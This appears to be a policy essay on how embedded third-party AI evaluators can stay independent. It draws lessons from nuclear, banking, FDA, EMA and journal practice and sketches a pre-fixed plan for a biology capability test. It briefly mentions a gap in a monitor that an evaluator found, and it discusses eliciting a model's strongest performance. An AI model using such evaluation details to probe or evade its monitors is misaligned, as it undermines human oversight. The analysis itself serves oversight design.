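How much an evaluator's pride matters depends on how people can check the repair. When Anthropic fixed the bug that METR had found, METR or anyone else with access could have repeated the original test to see if the monitor now worked. Pride has little effect on that kind of result, but it can much more easily influence a judgment about whether 112 is a fair measure of the model's ability.

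Even a clear pass on a repeated test is evidence only about the original gap, because the person who found it will naturally try the same approach again and may not think of a new gap that the repair has opened. It would make sense for the resident evaluator to confirm that the original fault is gone, since nobody else can do that as quickly, and for someone who did not recommend the repair to judge whether the whole system is good enough.

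The GovAI team suggests that the evaluation organisation's non-embedded staff should periodically review the residents' findings. That would help with familiarity, because the reviewers would not share an office with the developer, but it would help less with self-review, because they would still be judging their colleagues' work.

Keeping the evaluator out of repairs entirely also has a drawback. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, so METR had no advice of its own to defend, but it couldn't tell readers whether the fixes would work.

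### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Other industries already have resident inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

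Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners in large banks. Both involve desks on site and daily access, but bank examiners work for a government agency with a legal right to be there, and a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot replace the agency. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Examiners also apply established rules, whereas embedded AI evaluators still have to work out what counts as adequate while they do the work.

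These industries restrict how long people stay and where they go next. Nuclear inspectors have to rotate. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job or paid consulting work with a bank they supervised. Senior audit staff must also wait a year before taking a senior financial position at a client, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over after five years.

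A waiting period discourages leniency, and it also protects the developer's secrets if it covers rival companies. The GovAI team points out that an evaluator bound by such a rule could be less of a risk to those secrets than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a competitor directly. But some skilled people will not take a job that closes off the best-paid employers in their field.

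These rotation rules show that regulators and legislators expected the familiarity that comes with long stays to make judgement more lenient, but they don't show how large the effect is. The AI cases are too recent to settle that question. In early December 2026, METR's team had been at Anthropic for less than two months.

METR as an organisation has reviewed Anthropic's work since 2025, however, and its November review still disagreed with the company over the early warning threshold. That counts against the idea that repeated contact soon makes an evaluator compliant. But the disagreement concerned models from July, and METR agreed that the risk from them was low, so it was an easier test of METR's independence than a finding that would stop an imminent release.

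METR's footnote about the OpenAI investigation also suggests that rotation has limits. When an evaluator moves on after two years, their friendships with the developer's staff no longer affect the work, but the organisation still needs the developer to invite it back. Replacing one METR employee with another would not change that pressure. A legal right of access, such as bank examiners have, would reduce it more.

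Rotation is also less disruptive with several residents than with one. A developer that hosts at least two residents, as every American nuclear plant does, could replace them one at a time so that someone always knew the systems. The newcomer could then judge the repairs their predecessor had recommended. If both came from the same organisation, the newcomer would still be reviewing a colleague's work. Anthropic already uses METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it could ask one of them to check repairs that another had recommended.

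## Fields where one body advises on a study and then judges it

Drug regulators help companies plan trials, then decide whether the results justify selling the drug. Similarly, referees at some scientific journals now help improve a study before it begins and review it again afterwards. Both fields rely heavily on settling the important choices before anyone knows the results.

### Agreeing on a trial before it starts

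The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines on the basis of trials that companies mostly run themselves. A company that runs the wrong trial can lose years, so in 1997 Congress gave companies a way to get the agency's agreement to a trial's design in advance. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. The company meets FDA staff to discuss the trial and its place in the drug's development.
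2. Before it starts screening patients, the company submits the full protocol (the written plan of the trial), a statistical analysis plan and specific questions. It has to justify the dose, the choice of patients, the outcomes it will measure and its method of limiting false positives. A clinical trial that has already begun doesn't qualify.
3. FDA staff review the critical parts of the design, not every line, and reply within 45 days unless they need outside advice.
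4. If the two sides agree, FDA confirms this in writing. If they don't, the company can revise the plan, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway.
5. Once the trial begins, FDA can change the agreement only with the company's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division identifies a new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness.
6. When the company applies for approval, FDA reviews all the evidence. A trial that followed the agreed plan can still fail to win approval.

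The agreement restrains both sides. FDA can't reject the main outcome measure just because it dislikes the result, and a company that switches to a more flattering measure halfway through loses the agreement's protection. FDA can also rescind an agreement if the company left out relevant facts, but rescissions are rare. By the end of 2016, the FDA centre that handles most drugs had issued more than 1,000 agreements and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent of them.

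One of the exceptions involved Amarin, which makes a heart drug derived from fish oil. Amarin and FDA had agreed on a trial that measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and the drug lowered them as hoped. But other companies' trials had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks, and in 2013 FDA rescinded the agreement. In 2018 a much larger Amarin trial, which counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events, found about 25 per cent fewer of them among patients who took the drug. FDA's doubts about the first trial were reasonable, because a trial that measured only triglycerides could not have shown this reduction.

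### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives a lot of advice but doesn't bind itself to it. EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2026) reports 7,415 pieces of scientific advice from 1995 to June 2026, excluding follow-ups.

A company sends EMA its questions and a proposed answer to each. Two members of the Scientific Advice Working Party act as coordinators, and the company has no say in who they are. Each coordinator's team writes a report within about 20 days, and the whole working party discusses both reports around day 30. If the issues are straightforward, the company gets a letter by day 40. Otherwise it attends a meeting around day 60 and gets the letter by day 70. The committee that adopts the letter will also later recommend whether to approve the drug.

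The European Medicines Agency's scientific advice covers plans that a company can still change. According to the *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025), the advisers do not assess in advance whether existing data would be good enough for approval. They will discuss a trial already under way only if the company could still change it without damaging it. The advice binds neither side, but a company that departs from it must justify doing so when it applies for approval.

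Companies that follow the European Medicines Agency's advice do better. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer and colleagues, 2015) found that 85 per cent of applicants who complied with the advice they received got a positive opinion, compared with 41 per cent of those whose trials did not comply. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom and colleagues, 2010), which looked at 188 earlier applications, found that getting advice made no clear difference by itself, but following it did.

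Companies were not randomly assigned to follow the advice, so the higher approval rate among those that did may not be due only to better trials. A company may ignore the advice because it can't afford the recommended trial or because it suspects that its drug is too weak to pass, and either problem would also make approval less likely. Regnstrom and colleagues also found that larger companies won approval more often.

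EMA may also favour trials that follow its own advice. It openly takes compliance into account, so if two trials were equally informative, the one that followed the advice could be more likely to win approval. Approval rates can't separate this effect from a real improvement in the trials, because EMA both gives the advice and judges the results. Stronger evidence that the advice helps would be studies by outsiders finding that drugs whose trials followed it later proved safer or more effective. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it cited the number of its clients' tests it later certified as evidence that its advice worked.

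### Advisers who later become assessors

In 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates EU institutions, opened an inquiry into these contacts between EMA and drug companies. When a company applies for approval, EMA's committee appoints two lead assessors. EMA told O'Reilly that in about 10 per cent of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the lead assessors had earlier coordinated the advice on the same drug, and that in one case each year, both had.

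EMA defended the overlap, saying that some areas of medicine have very few qualified experts and that excluding any of them could harm public health. Nearly all the national regulators and industry groups that responded to the inquiry found the safeguards adequate. They said that large groups make the decisions and that using the same experts keeps EMA's position consistent. Many academics and civil society groups disagreed. They worried that experts might feel bound by their earlier advice and fear for their reputations if they changed their minds, even if the evidence had changed.

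The European Ombudsman's July 2019 *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* largely sides with the critics on the principle. The Ombudsman accepted that planning a trial and judging its results are different tasks, and that the committee sometimes overrules its rapporteurs. But the rapporteurs write the draft reports that the committee discusses, so their views could strongly influence the debate. She asked EMA to separate advisers from assessors as far as possible, and in every case to have at least one rapporteur who had not played a prominent part in the advice. She also asked EMA to publish its reasons for any exception and a log of its advice naming the experts involved.

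O'Reilly cited no drug for which the overlap had led to a wrong decision, and her suggestions were not binding. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, said the case had in effect been dropped. EMA promised to study the suggestions in detail. Its 2025 guidance still says that assessors are appointed regardless of any earlier role in giving advice. Advisers therefore get no preference, but O'Reilly had wanted the committee to count their earlier role against them.

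A new EU law on medicines enters into force on 23 December 2026, although most of it will apply only from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026). The law leaves advice and assessment with the same committee, but EMA will have to publish the key areas of its advice once a drug has been through the approval process. Following the advice may also become more profitable. *Getting Ready For The EU Pharma Package Part 3* (Zhuleku, 2026) explains that a drug can get longer market protection if its trials compare it with a treatment chosen on EMA's advice.

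### Help after the results

The worst recent controversy over a regulator's closeness to a company concerned help the regulator gave after the trials. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, one trial seemed to show a modest benefit at the high dose, but the other did not. FDA staff then worked with Biogen on interpreting the results.

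*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an investigation by the staff of two US House committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. It found that FDA had failed to document many of its contacts properly. FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, even though FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed with the favourable reading of the data.

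None of the 11 outside advisers who voted accepted the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. Late in the review, it had switched to a faster route that let it rely on the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The congressional staff called the process "rife with irregularities". FDA replied that it had based the decision on the science and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job.

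The contacts may not have caused the approval. FDA staff could have found the data convincing, and patients badly wanted a treatment. But EMA's committee reviewed the same trials and recommended refusing the drug, so a favourable reading was not inevitable.

This help differed from a special protocol assessment because FDA and Biogen already knew the results. In choosing which patients, doses or analyses to emphasise, they were also choosing whether the drug appeared to work. The same problem would arise in the biology case if the developer and its evaluator saw a score of 126 and then decided together which questions were ambiguous. Even if they were right about every question they removed, nobody could tell whether they would have removed the same ones after a score of 104.

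### Journals that accept a paper before the results exist

Psychologists developed a more formal way to separate the two stages. Ordinary journals review a study after it is finished and have tended to prefer papers that confirm their hypotheses. This gives researchers a reason to try several analyses and report the one that supports their hypothesis, or to leave disappointing studies unpublished. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* introduced an alternative, the Registered Report, which several hundred journals now offer.

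Before collecting data, the researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Referees judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it, and they can ask for a larger sample, a better control group or a different analysis. Once the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers then do the study and submit the full paper, usually to the same referees. The referees check that the researchers followed the plan, that the data pass any quality checks set in advance, and that the conclusions fit the results. The researchers can add analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them. The journal can reject the paper if they broke the plan, but not because the hypothesis was wrong.

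*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96 per cent supported their first hypothesis, against 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

The 96 per cent figure is hard to believe even on its own. Suppose every study was large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, only about 90 per cent of the studies would support them. The 44 per cent figure is about what one would expect if slightly under half of the hypotheses were true, given the same chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.

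But the gap of 52 percentage points doesn't measure how much bias the format removes. Researchers chose which format to use, and those who expected a negative result had reason to prefer a journal that would publish it. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which often set out to test doubtful findings. Among the original studies, 50 per cent had positive results, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Scheel and colleagues also found their ordinary papers by searching for a phrase about testing a hypothesis, and papers that use the phrase may not be typical.

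A lower rate of positive results doesn't prove that the studies were better, either. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) assessed quality more directly in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, by having 353 researchers rate Registered Reports and comparable ordinary papers on 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods. The Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19. This supports the idea that early review improves a study, although better researchers may have chosen the format, and the raters could often tell which papers were Registered Reports.

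Referees of a Registered Report judge a study that they helped to design. They may well be too easy on its methods when they review the finished paper, but they have done most of their judging of the methods by then, and they can't make the paper more publishable by favouring one result. The researchers also have less reason to favour one, because the journal has already promised to publish. An AI developer still has a strong preference even if its evaluator commits to publishing any score, because it can release the model without extra safeguards only if the score is low enough.

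### The statistician who sees the data early

In a large drug trial, somebody has to look at the results before it ends, in case the drug is harming people or is so effective that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo. An outside data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians usually does this. It needs a statistician to prepare reports that show which patients got the drug.

FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) favours giving the interim reports to a statistician independent of the sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial), even though the sponsor's own statistician designed the study and knows it well. The sponsor's statistician may have to advise on changes during the trial, such as enrolling more patients or switching the main outcome. Someone who has seen that the drug is doing badly on one outcome and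 well on another can't give that advice neutrally, even with the best intentions. The sponsor's statistician therefore keeps working on the design without seeing the interim results, and the independent statistician stays out of design decisions.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows why sponsors shouldn't see early results. When about a quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths had occurred, patients on the drug had suffered 41 per cent fewer than patients on a placebo. The manufacturer, Orexigen, learned of this and disclosed it in a patent filing in 2015. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The trial's leaders ended it early after the disclosure, so it never reliably showed how the drug affects these risks.

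The separation can leave the committee with a statistician who doesn't know the trial well. Some statisticians who work on academic trials have argued that the study's own statistician should report to the committee, because a newcomer may not notice that one hospital is recording deaths late or that a strange result comes from a coding error. Sponsors can reduce this problem by having the independent statistician read the protocol and practise on data with the treatment labels scrambled, which teaches the newcomer how the trial works without giving the sponsor's staff any results.

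### Different bodies

The simplest way to apply this to the biology test would be to hire two organisations. One evaluator would help the developer write the 200 questions in spring. The other, with no part in that work, would judge the model in autumn and decide whether the questions were any good.

Having one evaluator advise and another certify removes the self-review threat, but the certifier may still hope for another contract if the developer picks and pays it. In a small field, the two evaluators may also swap roles on the next model, so neither will want to be known for embarrassing the other.

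EMA's figures suggest that separating the two roles is often practical. About two thirds of the drugs submitted for approval had received scientific advice, so an overlap in 10 per cent of all evaluations means an overlap in roughly 15 per cent of those with prior advice. In the other 85 per cent, neither lead assessor had coordinated the advice, even though EMA wasn't trying to avoid the overlap. A shortage of assessors is therefore a good reason to allow exceptions to a rule separating the roles, but it does little to justify having no rule.

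AI evaluators have far fewer people to draw on than EMA, which can use experts from regulators across Europe. Suppose only ten virologists have the laboratory experience and security clearance for the biology test. If six help write the questions, four remain to judge them, and some of them may work for a rival developer. Even EMA sometimes has to postpone advice when too many requests arrive at once. An AI developer that has to wait for a second team may release the model without one.

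A separate certifier might also reject a test a week before release, even though the adviser had recommended it. The developer would then have no accepted result, despite having followed expert advice in good faith. To avoid this, the certifier could comment on the plan before the test, but the more it contributes, the more it becomes an adviser too.

### Different teams in one body

A single evaluator could instead have one team advise on the questions and another certify the result. The advisers would never see the model's final answers, and the certifiers would not discuss the hidden questions with the advisers or the developer. The certifiers would then have no personal pride in the test, and the developer couldn't learn about the hidden questions from its advisers.

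The organisation would still have its reputation and income to protect, as India's credit rating agencies did when separate subsidiaries sold their other services. A director who oversees both teams could also pressure the certifiers without mentioning the questions. If the biology model scored 126 and the certifiers concluded the test was too easy to mean anything, the organisation would have to publicly criticise its own advice.

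This arrangement is cheaper than using two organisations, since the teams can share contracts, computers and secure access to the model. But it still needs two sets of experts. An evaluator with only two virologists would have to put one on each team, leaving neither with a colleague to check their work.

O'Reilly's minimum for EMA, at least one lead assessor who had not given the advice, would suit such an evaluator better than complete separation. A virologist who had worked on the questions and one who hadn't could each write a report on the result without seeing the other's draft, and the evaluator would publish both if they disagreed. The evaluator would still have the adviser's knowledge of the test, and readers could see whether having advised had led to a more generous verdict. The public log O'Reilly suggested would also help, and a system card that names the organisation could easily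 include its earlier advice.

### One body with a plan fixed in advance

The third possibility is for the same evaluator to do everything, but to fix the test, the threshold and the analysis before anyone sees a score. For the biology test, the plan could look like this:

| Decision | Fixed in spring | Grounds for changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 200 hidden questions, with answers that two virologists have checked | A virologist who hasn't seen the model's answers finds an error |
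| **Elicitation** | A version that doesn't refuse, a minimum set of tools and tokens, and a rule for when to stop trying new methods | Somebody finds a method that gets more correct answers without cheating |
| **Result** | Safeguards at 120 or more, a certificate at 108 or fewer, and neither in between | New evidence about what a model with a given score could help a novice do |
| **Publication** | The evaluator publishes the score and any changes to the plan | None |

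The limit of 108 comes from the same kind of reasoning that regulators apply to drugs, where a company has to show that its result is unlikely to be luck. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all such questions, a model that could answer exactly 60 per cent of the full set would get 108 or fewer right about one time in 20. A certificate with a limit of 119 would be much weaker, because nearly half of such models would get one. But under the stricter limit, a model with a true rate of 52 per cent, well below the threshold, would miss the certificate about a quarter of the time. More questions would reduce both kinds of error, but virologists would have to write them.

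An elicitation method is harder to fix in advance than the dose in a drug trial, because evaluators find out what works by trying things. The table therefore treats changes differently depending on their direction. The evaluator can at any time accept a new tool that produces more correct answers, once it has checked for cheating and confirmed the gain on fresh questions. A proposal to drop questions or remove a tool has to wait for the next model, because it would lower the score. This rule follows from developers' promise to base their safeguards on the strongest performance a model can give, though they may still call it unfair.

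A fixed plan doesn't change the evaluator's motives, but it leaves fewer chances to act on them. An evaluator that hopes for another contract can't quietly stop the elicitation at 118, because the stopping point is already set. The answer key is also settled before there is a score, so an evaluator that is proud of its questions can't change the key to defend them against a score it dislikes. This works only if outsiders can check the plan, and they couldn't check the thresholds for gpt-oss because OpenAI kept them private. The evaluator could leave a dated copy of the plan with a government institute, then publish the plan with the score, leaving out only the hidden questions.

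Agreeing on a plan in advance can't make a bad test good, though. If a third of the questions come from a textbook, the evaluator will have locked in that mistake, and it will be reluctant to admit this later because it agreed to the test. A developer could also follow the plan fully while its model was dangerous in a way the plan didn't cover. The FDA partly protects against this by reviewing the whole application, regardless of what it agreed about one trial.

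This arrangement needs the fewest experts, since the same virologists can advise and judge, but it takes more of their time at the start. FDA gives itself 45 days to review a company's finished plan, which would use up most of the time between two AI releases. An evaluator could still meet the release schedule by agreeing on one plan for a series of models and replacing the hidden questions each time, instead of negotiating a new plan before each release.

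The hardest part is deciding when to abandon the plan. Suppose a laboratory study in summer shows that novices can grow the virus with help from a model that gets only 90 questions right. The threshold of 120 would then be too high, much as Amarin's triglyceride measure no longer looked like good evidence of fewer heart attacks. An evaluator that set the threshold may be slow to accept this, and a developer about to release a model has good reason to insist on the original agreement. FDA must give written reasons before it rescinds an agreement, and the company gets a meeting and can appeal. An AI evaluator could adopt the same procedure but leave the decision to one or two virologists who had not worked on the plan. This would require far fewer independent experts than a second full evaluation, because they would be needed only when someone had new evidence.
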